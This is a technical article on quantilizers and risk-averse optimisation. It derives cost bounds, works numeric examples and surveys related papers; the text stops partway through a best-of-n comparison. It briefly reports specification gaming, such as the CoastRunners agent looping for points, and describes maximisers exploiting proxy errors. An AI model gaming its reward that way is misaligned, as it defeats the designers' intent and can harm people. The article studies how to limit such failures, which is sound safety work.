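# Quantilizer cost bounds and risk-averse optimisation: comparing cautious and maximising optimisers

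## The setting: an imperfect utility estimate and four ways to act on it

An expected utility maximiser is a standard model of an ideal decision-maker in artificial intelligence. It calculates the expected utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest value. This works well when the utility function covers everything the designers care about. Usually designers can write down or train only an approximation, and an optimiser that strongly maximises an approximation tends to choose actions for which the approximation is wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed optimisers that maximise less strongly. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions in a set that people already trust. A risk-averse optimiser considers a range of candidate utility functions and penalises actions that do badly under some of them. Both have mathematical guarantees that a maximiser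 lacks, though the guarantees rest on different assumptions.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Taylor's first two posts on them are dated 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016 on the *Quantilization* page of LessWrong, a discussion forum. The full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, the collected papers of a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The workshop took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, according to dblp's bibliography entry *AAAI Workshop*.

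### Why the top-ranked action is the one to doubt

The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. Milder cases have already happened. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and got its best score by circling and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. The score is a fair guide to how well a player is doing when the player is trying to win the race, but it was not a fair guide for the behaviour that scored highest. Agents that researchers evolved to walk reached high speeds by growing long legs and falling over.

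Part of the problem is a selection effect. If the estimates contain random error, the action with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) illustrates this with three options. The true rewards rise from option 1 to option 3, but the estimated rewards fall, because the estimate for option 1 is very uncertain and happened to come out high, so choosing the option with the highest estimate means choosing the worst one.

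The same researchers measured how large such errors can be in reward models, the networks that developers train on people's comparisons of answers and then use to score a language model's output. They trained ten reward models identically on the same data. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the ten scores for a single answer was between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the set of test questions, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of that spread is harmless, since a model that scores every answer two points higher still ranks them the same way. The models differed most on chat questions, where the variance of the difference in score between a good and a bad answer averaged 2.37, and least on reasoning questions, where it averaged 0.09.

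The other part of the problem arises even without random error. An estimate is accurate on ordinary actions if its average error is small, where the average weights each action by how often it occurs. An action that occurs once in a thousand times can have an error of 200 and add only 0.2 to the average, and ordinary use will seldom reveal that error. A search for the highest score does not weight actions by frequency, so it can select a rare action as readily as a common one.

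Both effects fall under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure is optimised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law and orders them roughly by when they appear as optimisation gets stronger. Selection on random error ("regressional") comes first, and the breakdown at unusual, extreme actions ("extremal") comes later. A proxy that has worked under a weak optimiser may therefore fail under a strong one.

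### The terms, and an example in numbers

The optimiser is given a proxy utility, U, which estimates each action's true value, and ranks actions by it. The hidden cost, c, is the amount by which U overstates an action's true value, or zero if U is exact or too low. The true value is therefore U − c, or more if U is too low. The optimiser does not know c.

The base distribution, γ, is a probability distribution over actions that people have reason to trust. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. Carey takes γ from human demonstrations of the task. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) points out that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, and proposes training a generative model on what people do. In every case, people trust the distribution as a whole. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with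 one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't vouch for any particular apple.

The base cost, k, quantifies that trust as the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from γ, or an upper limit on that expected cost. Carey states the same condition in terms of teaching. A good teacher may leave something out of the explicit instructions only if the demonstrations show it, so that the losses the instructions leave out average no more than k in the demonstrations.

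The following example has five classes of action. Every action within a class has the same proxy utility and the same hidden cost.

| Class | Base probability (γ) | Proxy utility (U) | Hidden cost (c) | True value (U − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.300 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.150 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0.049 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| E | 0.001 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

In the stock-market story, A to D would be ordinary trades of rising skill, and E would be a scheme that earns 100 but crashes the market, doing 200 worth of damage. The base distribution has an expected proxy utility of 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.294 + 0.1 = 2.094 and an expected cost of 0.001 × 200 = 0.2.

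The last two columns are for the reader, since an optimiser has access only to the first two and perhaps the figure for k. Sampling would not reliably supply the rest. Someone who drew 1,000 actions from the base distribution and checked each one would have a 37% chance of never drawing E, and would then find the proxy utility exact every time.

### Maximiser, imitator and quantilizer

The maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy utility, regardless of how often anyone has taken that action before. The imitator draws an action from γ and ignores U.

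A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by proxy utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, and draws from that part in proportion to the base probabilities. The fraction q (0 < q ≤ 1) measures probability under γ, not the number of actions. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top tenth, by proxy utility, of what the trusted source would do.

The exact definition has to deal with actions that sit on the edge of the top fraction. For an action a, let m be the total base probability of all actions with a strictly higher proxy utility, and let t be the total base probability of all actions with the same proxy utility as a, including a itself. The quantilizer chooses a with probability

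- γ(a)/q, if m + t is at most q, so that a and its ties all fit inside the top fraction;
- 0, if m is q or more, so that better actions have already filled it;
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − m)/t, if the edge runs through the group of ties.

In the last case, the tied actions share the remaining room in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose q is 0.1, the actions above the edge have a total base probability of 0.06, and two actions tie at the edge with base probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. The remaining room is 0.04, which the tied actions split three to one, into 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing by q gives them final probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The actions above the edge together get the other 0.6.

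*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this proportional rule. Carey's definition puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so one may get a full share and another nothing. The choice of rule can change the expected hidden cost if one of the tied actions is bad. Both rules obey the probability cap, meaning that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. This cap guarantees that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base cost.

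At q = 1 the quantilizer discards no actions, so it is the same as the imitator. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that have some probability under γ. An unrestricted maximiser may take an action that the trusted source would never take.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. A well-known objection to satisficing is that building a maximiser and handing it the task would also clear the threshold. A quantilizer is less exposed to this objection. If people almost never delegate to a maximiser, the base distribution γ gives that action a tiny probability, and the cap lets the quantilizer raise it by a factor of at most 1/q. This reply fails if such delegation is common under γ.

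### The risk-averse optimiser and its measure of risk

To be cautious, the fourth chooser needs a reward posterior, a probability distribution over what the true reward function might be. ("Reward" is the usual word for utility in machine learning.) The chooser does not need a trusted distribution over actions, although designers often give it one as well. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) lists several ways to get a posterior, including Bayesian inference from a person's demonstrations and inference from a proxy reward that a designer wrote down. The posterior normally comes as a sample of candidate reward functions. An ensemble of separately trained reward models is a rougher substitute.

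The risk-averse optimiser calculates the value of a course of action under each candidate utility function, which gives a distribution of values. It then applies a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution into a single number and gives bad outcomes extra weight, and prefers the course of action with the best number. If it used the plain average instead, it would be a maximiser with the average of the candidates as its proxy utility.

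One way to give bad outcomes weight is to subtract a penalty for variance, and Banerjee and colleagues build their method on reward variance. Brown and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. Take a course of action with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.15 |
| −40 | 0.05 |

The ordinary average is 8 + 0 − 2 = 6. The CVaR at 10% is the average over the worst outcomes, taken until their probabilities add up to 0.10. The outcome −40 accounts for 0.05, and part of the probability of the outcome 0 makes up the other 0.05, so the CVaR is (0.05 × −40 + 0.05 × 0)/0.10 = −20. A larger percentage makes the measure less cautious, and at 100% it equals the ordinary average of 6. At 5% or below, it equals the worst case, −40.

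An older measure, value at risk, is the outcome at the edge of the worst tenth, which here is 0. It would still be 0 if the worst outcome were −4,000, whereas the CVaR would fall to −2,000. Brown and colleagues give this insensitivity to outcomes beyond that edge as one reason to prefer CVaR. Another is that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

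Calculating CVaR requires care here because only part of the middle outcome's probability falls in the worst fraction. A common textbook formula averages every outcome at or below the value at risk. In the example, that includes all of the probability on outcome 0, so the formula averages over a fifth of the total probability and gives −10. Samples of reward functions always put positive probability on individual outcomes, so Brown and colleagues use a more general formula. If β is the worst fraction, CVaR is the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/β. At β = 0.1 the maximum is at σ = 0, which gives 0 − 2/0.1 = −20, as before. Unlike this report, they write α for one minus the worst fraction, so their α = 0.9 is a CVaR at 10%.

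The three-outcome table can describe two situations. In the first, the reward function is known and chance decides the outcome, which is called aleatoric risk. In the second, the policy's results are settled, but they would be worth 10, 0 or −40 on average depending on which of three candidate reward functions is the true one. This is called epistemic risk, because it comes from lack of knowledge. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with aleatoric risk, while theirs deals with epistemic risk about the reward function.

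CVaR is calculated the same way for a gamble as for uncertainty about the reward function, but repetition affects the two differently. Over many independent rounds of the gamble in the example, the results average out to 6 a round. But if the true reward function is the one that gives −40, the policy averages −40 a round however often the agent repeats it, and only better evidence about what people want will help.

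Class E in the running example is a case of the second kind. According to the proxy utility, E yields 100 every time. An agent that fears only bad luck and takes the proxy utility as given would therefore have no reason to avoid E. The fourth chooser would see E as risky only if some candidate reward functions in its posterior count the hidden cost.

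## Deriving the quantilizer's cost bound

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is the expected hidden cost of relying on the base distribution γ. In MIRI's two examples, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as relying on γ, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer costs at most 100 times as much.

### From the probability cap to the cost bound

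Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. The proof has three steps:

1. Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. This is the probability cap.
2. Q(a) × c(a) ≤ γ(a) × c(a)/q, after multiplying both sides by the action's hidden cost.
3. Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ k/q, after adding up over all actions.

The sum on the left of step 3 is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. The sum in the middle is the expected hidden cost under γ, which is at most k by assumption.

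Step 1 follows from the definition of the quantilizer, which gives each action a probability of γ(a)/q, zero or, for tied actions at the edge, γ(a)/q multiplied by (q − m)/t. That factor is less than 1 because the edge falls inside the tied group only if m + t is greater than q. Carey proves the cap for the arbitrary-order tie rule, which puts a single action on the edge and gives it the probability left over from the actions above it. The edge action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so the leftover probability is at most the edge action's γ(a)/q.

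Step 2 requires hidden cost to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The base cost k must therefore count only the proxy utility's overstatements, without subtracting its understatements. Suppose the proxy overstates the value of half the trusted actions by 10 and understates the other half by 10. The average error is zero, but k is 5. A 0.5-quantilizer might keep exactly the overstated half, and its expected hidden cost would then be 10, which is 5/0.5. Letting the errors cancel would set k to zero and wrongly give a bound of zero.

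The proof doesn't use the ranking by proxy utility. An agent that drew from the bottom tenth of γ, or from a tenth chosen alphabetically, would have the same bound. The bound therefore holds even if the proxy utility is badly wrong, provided k takes the error into account. The proof also doesn't require knowing the cost function or which actions are bad, only a limit on the average cost under γ.

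The same argument limits probabilities. If every action in some set has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of choosing an action from that set. So if an action drawn from the base distribution is in the set with probability p, the quantilizer chooses from the set with probability at most p/q. The cost c(a) can also be the probability that action a leads to some outcome. If p is the probability of that outcome under the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is again at most p/q, as long as each action has the same chance of leading to the outcome whoever takes it.

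One of MIRI's examples is a system meant to reduce cancer rates that could do so by making some other fatal illness more common. If one in 100,000 of the trusted source's plans would do that, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 times. This form of the bound is useful when people can estimate how rare a disaster is but can't agree on how much utility would be lost. It gives no information when p is at least q, since p/q is then at least 1. The bound also limits good outcomes. If one in a million of the trusted source's plans contains a brilliant new treatment, the same quantilizer picks one at most once in 10,000 times.

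### Only policies under the cap have the guarantee

The cap implies the cost bound. Taylor also proved the converse, that a policy that meets the bound for every non-negative cost function must obey the cap.

Suppose a policy chooses each action a with probability P(a) and breaks the cap at one action, a\*, so that P(a\*) is greater than γ(a\*)/q. If γ(a\*) is positive, an adversary can choose a cost function that is 1/γ(a\*) at a\* and zero everywhere else. The expected cost under γ is then γ(a\*) × 1/γ(a\*) = 1. The policy's expected cost is P(a\*)/γ(a\*), which is greater than 1/q, so the policy breaks the bound. If γ(a\*) is zero, the adversary can put any positive cost on a\*, and the policy's expected cost is then positive while the bound is zero.

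In the running example, suppose a policy chooses E with probability 0.02, above the cap of 0.01 for q = 0.1. If E has a cost of 1,000 and all other actions have zero cost, the base cost is 1 and the policy's expected cost is 20, which exceeds the bound of 10.

The adversary represents the designer's ignorance of the cost function. A designer who knows only that the average cost is k can't rule out any cost function with that average, and so has to plan for the least favourable one.

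By the converse, a designer who requires the 1/q bound for every cost function must choose a policy that obeys the cap. The one with the highest expected proxy utility gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy under the cap shifts probability to actions ranked no higher, so it can't have higher expected proxy utility. This greedy procedure is quantilization, which is why MIRI calls quantilization optimal among strategies that are "low-cost in this respect".

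The argument also gives a way to grade any policy, not just quantilizers. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, states the guarantee in terms of t, the largest value of P(a)/γ(a) over all actions. The policy's expected hidden cost is at most t × k, and Carey shows that no smaller limit holds for every cost function, because the whole base cost may come from the action with the largest ratio. The value of t is at most 1/q for a quantilizer and exactly 1 for an imitator.

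### The bound in the running example

The 0.1-quantilizer fills its top tenth from the highest proxy utility down. Class E contributes 0.001 of base probability and class D contributes 0.049. The remaining 0.05 comes from class C, which has 0.15. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.01 for E, 0.49 for D and 0.50 for C. Only E has a hidden cost, so the expected hidden cost is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The base cost is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2/0.1 = 2, which the quantilizer's cost equals. The maximiser always takes E, so its expected hidden cost is 200, a thousand times the base cost.

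The bound is tight here because of how the cost is distributed across the classes. Each row of the table below keeps the base cost at 0.2 but assigns all of it to a single class. The last row is the running example.

| Class with all the cost | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Hidden cost of each action | Quantilizer's expected cost | Maximiser's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
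| B | 0.300 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.49 | 4.08 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 200 |

The quantilizer reaches its limit when the cost sits on actions whose probability it multiplies by the full factor of 10. It pays less when the cost sits on C, which it multiplies by 3.3, and nothing when the cost sits on actions that it never takes. (The most that any policy under the cap can pay is the average hidden cost over the costliest tenth of γ, which is a CVaR.)

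In four of the five rows the maximiser's hidden cost is zero, and in two of those the quantilizer's is positive, so the quantilizer does not always have the lower cost. However, its cost is at most 2 wherever the cost falls, while the maximiser's is either zero or 200, depending on a fact the designer doesn't know. The argument for preferring the quantilizer therefore depends on taking seriously the last row, where the maximiser's cost is 200, and Goodhart's law is a reason to do so.

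The bound also limits only the expected cost. The 0.1-quantilizer still takes E once in a hundred draws on average, and it then incurs the full cost of 200, as the maximiser would. An expected cost of at most 2 does mean that the probability of a cost of 200 or more is at most 2/200, or 1%, but nothing in the proof limits how large a single loss can be. If E cost 200,000 instead of 200, the base cost would be 200, the quantilizer's expected cost would be 2,000, and the bound would still hold.

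That case also shows that the bound is relative to γ. It guarantees that a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as costly as the trusted source, which is reassuring only if a cost that high is tolerable. The bound covers a single draw, so a long series of separate draws needs its own analysis.

### Why choosing a single action has no useful bound

A policy that always takes the same action a has P(a) = 1, so its ratio t is 1/γ(a) and its worst-case expected cost is k/γ(a). If the trusted source takes that action half the time, the worst case is only twice the base cost. Determinism is therefore a problem only when the trusted source rarely takes the chosen action, which is often true of the action with the highest proxy utility.

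The ratio also depends on how finely the actions are divided. The maximiser's cost in the running example was a thousand times the base cost because every action in class E has the same hidden cost. Suppose instead that E consists of ten schemes, each with a base probability of 0.0001, and only one does any damage. With the same base cost of 0.2, that scheme could cost 2,000, and a maximiser that chose it would incur ten thousand times the base cost. The 0.1-quantilizer would choose it with probability at most 0.001, so its expected cost would still be no more than 2.

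Real actions can be divided so finely that any one of them has a tiny base probability. For example, if a plan has 100 steps and the trusted source chooses each by a fair coin toss, every complete plan has a base probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. A policy that commits to one plan then has a worst-case cost of about 10³⁰ times the base cost. If actions form a continuum, each has probability zero, and Carey points out that the performance of any rule that picks a single action then has no lower bound.

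Carey's point also applies to rules that look more cautious than a maximiser. Suppose a rule compromises between imitation and optimisation by scoring each action on its proxy utility plus a bonus for being typical of the trusted source. If the rule always takes the highest-scoring action, it is as exposed as the maximiser, because it still puts all its probability on one action. At the time, all the published methods Carey knew of for combining reinforcement learning with imitation used variations on such a weighted sum.

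In the running example, we can treat each class as a single action and score it by U(a) + w × ln γ(a), where w is the weight on typicality. Class E scores highest for every w up to about 15.9, and class A scores highest above that. As w increases, the rule switches directly from the disastrous action to the most common and least useful one, and it does not choose B, C or D at any weight.

The weight w needed to avoid E also depends on how large the error in the proxy utility is. If E had a proxy utility of 10,000 instead of 100, w would have to be above about 1,609. A designer who doesn't know how large the errors get can't choose w with any confidence. The quantilizer uses only the order of the proxy utilities, so it behaves the same whether E scores 100 or 10,000.

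### A theorem about capable maximisers of a proxy

The comparison so far relies on an adversary who chooses where the hidden cost sits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable maximiser of a proxy does badly on average, even without an adversary. This responds to an objection that a defender of maximisers could raise, that the world is not an adversary and a reasonable proxy may well be accurate at its maximum.

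In this model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a proxy. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how they came about.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They compare this to a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently maximising a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world beyond recognition, so the researchers expect the second baseline to be much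 lower than the first. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if maximising it is to reach the safety threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))].

Here v is the safety threshold, and ε is the average true reward from maximising the best unrelated reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The quantity p measures attainability. For each outcome, we average the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the largest of these averages.

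The expression in square brackets grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy therefore has to rank roughly 1/p safe outcomes highly, so that there are others to fall back on if the first is unattainable.

How demanding this is depends on the inputs. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so reaching that minimum would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not impossible number. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. The bracket alone would reach a terabyte only if ε were about 2 to the power of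 minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if outcomes are raw data streams, almost all of which would be noise, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Like the adversary, these assumptions make harm harder to avoid, because they prevent a system from learning to avoid harm in the ordinary way, by generalising from a few examples.

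Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into known groups. True reward is the same throughout a group and independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to reaching a group. They argue that p may remain tiny if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That is a demanding condition for a large group. Since the most attainable group sets p, a single group the agent could nearly always reach, such as "things carry on much as before", would bring 1/p down to about 1.

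The theorem covers a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. It doesn't apply to updating the proxy as the agent acts, which Marklund and colleagues suggest. They present their results as covering any objective that current industrial methods produce, but note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with frozen parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly optimise an objective once deployed, and they leave open when it would behave as though it did.

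The last theorem concerns limited optimisation, so it is the closest to the case for quantilizers. The optimisation starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and shifts it towards higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. The theorem shows that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some strength of optimisation together beat the uninformed baseline, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. But it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof uses a proxy made of a weak signal of the true reward plus independent random noise, and a designer's actual proxy may have quite different errors.

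The running example has such a proxy. With γ as the starting distribution, the same penalty gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(λU(a)), where λ is the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 this is the imitator, with an expected true value of 1.894. At λ = 0.02 the expected true value falls to about 1.31, and at λ = 0.1 the policy chooses E about 95% of the time. E's probability under this penalty depends on how large its proxy utility is, whereas the 0.1-quantilizer gives E a probability of 0.01 however high that utility is.

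## Choosing q: how much utility to buy for how much possible cost

A smaller q raises a quantilizer's expected proxy utility, but it also raises k/q, the limit on its expected hidden cost. In the running example, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the expected proxy utility from 5.94 to 7.88 and doubles the cost limit from 2 to 4. The utility gain of 1.94 is slightly less than the added possible cost of 2, so q = 0.1 is slightly better. A designer who knows k can compare every q this way and choose the best.

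The comparison can ignore all policies except quantilizers, because by the greedy argument above no other policy under the same cap has a higher expected proxy utility. If M is the proxy utility at the edge of the top fraction, the quantilizer's lead over another such policy is

Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ P(a)U(a) = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − M).

No term on the right is negative, because the quantilizer gives actions above M as much probability as the cap allows and gives actions below M no probability.

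### The guaranteed value and the stopping rule

The guaranteed value of a policy is its expected proxy utility minus the largest expected hidden cost that the assumptions allow. If the designer knows only k, that largest cost is t × k, where t is the policy's largest ratio P(a)/γ(a). Taylor proved that the policy with the highest guaranteed value is a quantilizer for some q, and Carey restates the result for demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 1/t has at least as much expected proxy utility as any policy with largest ratio t, and its cost limit is no higher, so the designer only has to choose q.

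| q | Expected proxy utility | Cost limit k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.094 | 0.2 | 1.894 |
| 0.5 | 3.188 | 0.4 | 2.788 |
| 0.2 | 4.97 | 1 | 3.97 |
| 0.1 | 5.94 | 2 | 3.94 |
| 0.05 | 7.88 | 4 | 3.88 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 20 | −4.6 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The best choice is q = 0.2, which has about twice the guaranteed value of the imitator. The guaranteed value hardly changes as q falls from 0.2 to 0.05, then drops quickly and is negative below about 0.018. In this example, the guaranteed value equals the expected true value because all the cost comes from class E, which every quantilizer in the table makes 1/q times as likely as the imitator does.

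There is a quicker way to find the best q than trying many values. Let S be the sum of γ(a)U(a) over the top fraction, so that the guaranteed value is G = (S − k)/q. Suppose the designer widens the fraction by a slice with base probability p and proxy utility u. The new guaranteed value is

(S + pu − k)/(q + p) = (qG + pu)/(q + p).

The new guaranteed value is a weighted average of the old one, G, and the next action's proxy utility, u, so it exceeds G only if u does. The rule is to start with the action that has the highest proxy utility and keep widening while u exceeds the current G. Each further action scores no higher than the one before, so once u no longer exceeds G, further widening can't help.

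In the example, class E alone gives a guaranteed value of (0.1 − 0.2)/0.001 = −100. Class D scores 6, so adding it raises the guaranteed value to 3.88 at q = 0.05. Class C scores 4, slightly above 3.88, so adding it raises the guaranteed value to 3.97 at q = 0.2. Class B scores only 2, which would lower the guaranteed value, so the designer stops at q = 0.2.

At the best guaranteed value, v, the average amount by which the trusted actions exceed v, counting those below v as zero, equals k. For v = 3.97, the three top classes contribute 0.001 × 96.03 + 0.049 × 2.03 + 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.2. If the trusted actions all score about the same, selecting the higher-scoring ones gains too little utility to offset the added possible cost, so imitation is better than quantilizing. If k is above 2.094 in the example, even the best guaranteed value is negative, and a designer who could get zero by doing nothing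 should do nothing.

### Misjudging the base cost

The best q increases in steps as k increases. In the example, it is 0.001 for k below 0.094, 0.05 for k up to 0.194, 0.2 up to 0.594, 0.5 up to 1.094, and 1 above that. The next table shows what happens if the designer assumes a different k when the true k is 0.2.

| Assumed k | q chosen | Guaranteed value the designer expects | Guaranteed value with the true k |
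|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 80 | −100 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.88 | 3.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.97 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.188 | 2.788 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.094 | 1.894 |

Misestimating k by a factor of two in either direction loses almost nothing here, but a factor of ten matters. Overestimating k tenfold leads to plain imitation and loses about 2, whereas underestimating it tenfold leads the designer to take E every time. Underestimating is worse because an error in k is multiplied by 1/q in the guaranteed value, and an underestimate also leads to a smaller q. A designer who is unsure of k should therefore err on the high side.

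An inflated proxy utility can cause the same failure. For a fixed q, the quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, but the stopping rule uses their size. Suppose E scored 10,000 instead of 100 and the designer still believed that k was 0.2. The rule would stop at E, and the designer would calculate a guaranteed value of 9,800. If the true value of E were still −100, its hidden cost would be 10,100 and the true k would be 10.1. With that k, the rule would go back to q = 0.2 and a guaranteed value of 3.97. So a designer who finds a few enormous scores should check whether the old estimate of k still holds before using them to choose q.

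### Estimating the base cost from samples

The obvious way to estimate k is to draw actions from γ, find out what each one did and average the hidden costs. This only works for harm that people can recognise afterwards, and detecting rare harm takes many draws. If none of n draws is bad, the designer can be about 95% confident that bad actions have a probability below 3/n. If no action can cost more than B, then k is at most about 3B/n. With B = 200, showing that k is no more than 0.2 takes about 3,000 draws with no bad actions among them.

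The calculation needs the upper limit B, although the proof of the cost bound does not. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* claims that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action is unbounded, and Jermyn replies that he doubts useful limits exist. The claim is too strong for the theorem, which requires only a finite average cost. But it is a fair warning about estimation, because a sample can't rule out an action that is too rare for it to detect and costs more than anyone assumed.

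Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, skip the estimate of k and set the cap directly from the trusted policy's record. They start with a safe policy, an optimised policy that nobody has tested, and a tolerance for expected loss. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw actions from the safe policy and record the loss from each.
2. For a trial limit β, give each action either its probability under the optimised policy or β times its probability under the safe policy, whichever is smaller. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
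3. Estimate the expected loss of the resulting policy by weighting each recorded loss by how much more often this policy would take that action. Add one imaginary draw with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight.
4. Raise β step by step, and keep the last value before the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

The imaginary draw stands in for what the sample may have missed. In the running example, B = 200, the tolerance is 2 and none of the 1,000 recorded draws is E. If r is the largest ratio after rescaling, the estimated loss is about 200r/(1,000 + r), so r can be at most about 10.1. If one of the draws had been E, and the new policy took E as often as the limit allows, the estimate would double for any given r, and r could be at most about 5.0. The true expected loss would be 2.02 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. The first figure is slightly over the tolerance, which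 the method permits because its guarantee applies to the average over the samples the designer might have drawn.

That guarantee includes an extra term for instability, which is how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one recorded draw is swapped for another. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most the tolerance plus this instability times the larger of the tolerance and B minus the tolerance. With B = 200 and a tolerance of 2, an instability of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound. The extra term matters most when a single rare draw can halve the limit, as E does here. In practice, Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to compute.

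One test of the method used a synthetic version of biological sequence design, where a loss means proposing an infeasible sequence. Without the cap, more than 80% of the proposals became infeasible. Moderate caps reduced that share and gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The designer could check feasibility after every proposal, which is much easier than recognising an unanticipated harm.

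### Running a quantilizer by sampling

Anyone who can draw actions from γ and score them can run a quantilizer in two stages, without listing and scoring every possible action. They first draw a large batch, score it and note the score that separates the top fraction q from the rest. They then draw new actions one at a time until they accept one. They accept any action that beats the noted score, and accept an action that ties with it with the probability (q − m)/t from the definition. For q = 0.1 in the running example, they would accept D and E, accept C one time in three, and reject A and B.

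The second stage takes 1/q draws on average, and the first stage needs a batch much larger than 1/q. With a batch of 1,000 and a target of q = 0.1, the fraction that passes will usually be within about 0.01 or 0.02 of the target. With the same batch and a target of 0.001, the typical error is as large as the target, so the agent may be using a much smaller q than the designer chose.

Jermyn objects that drawing many actions adds little optimisation. The gain is log₂(1/q) bits, so ten draws add 3.3 bits and a thousand add 10. He suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for larger models and longer training. One commenter replies that developers could do the drawing once, then train a second model on the actions that passed the filter.

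Carey similarly trained networks to imitate the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. He notes that errors can arise because the network learns from a sample of γ instead of γ itself, and because it only approximates the quantilizer. The network could give some probability to actions that no demonstrator would take. The cap allows these actions no probability, so the cost bound would no longer strictly apply.

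### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n is a simpler procedure that draws n actions from γ and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility. Language model developers often use it, with a reward model as the proxy. It also limits the probability of choosing any action a to at most nγ(a), because a turns up an average of nγ(a) times in n draws and can't be chosen more often than it turns up. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cost bound as the 0.1-quantilizer.

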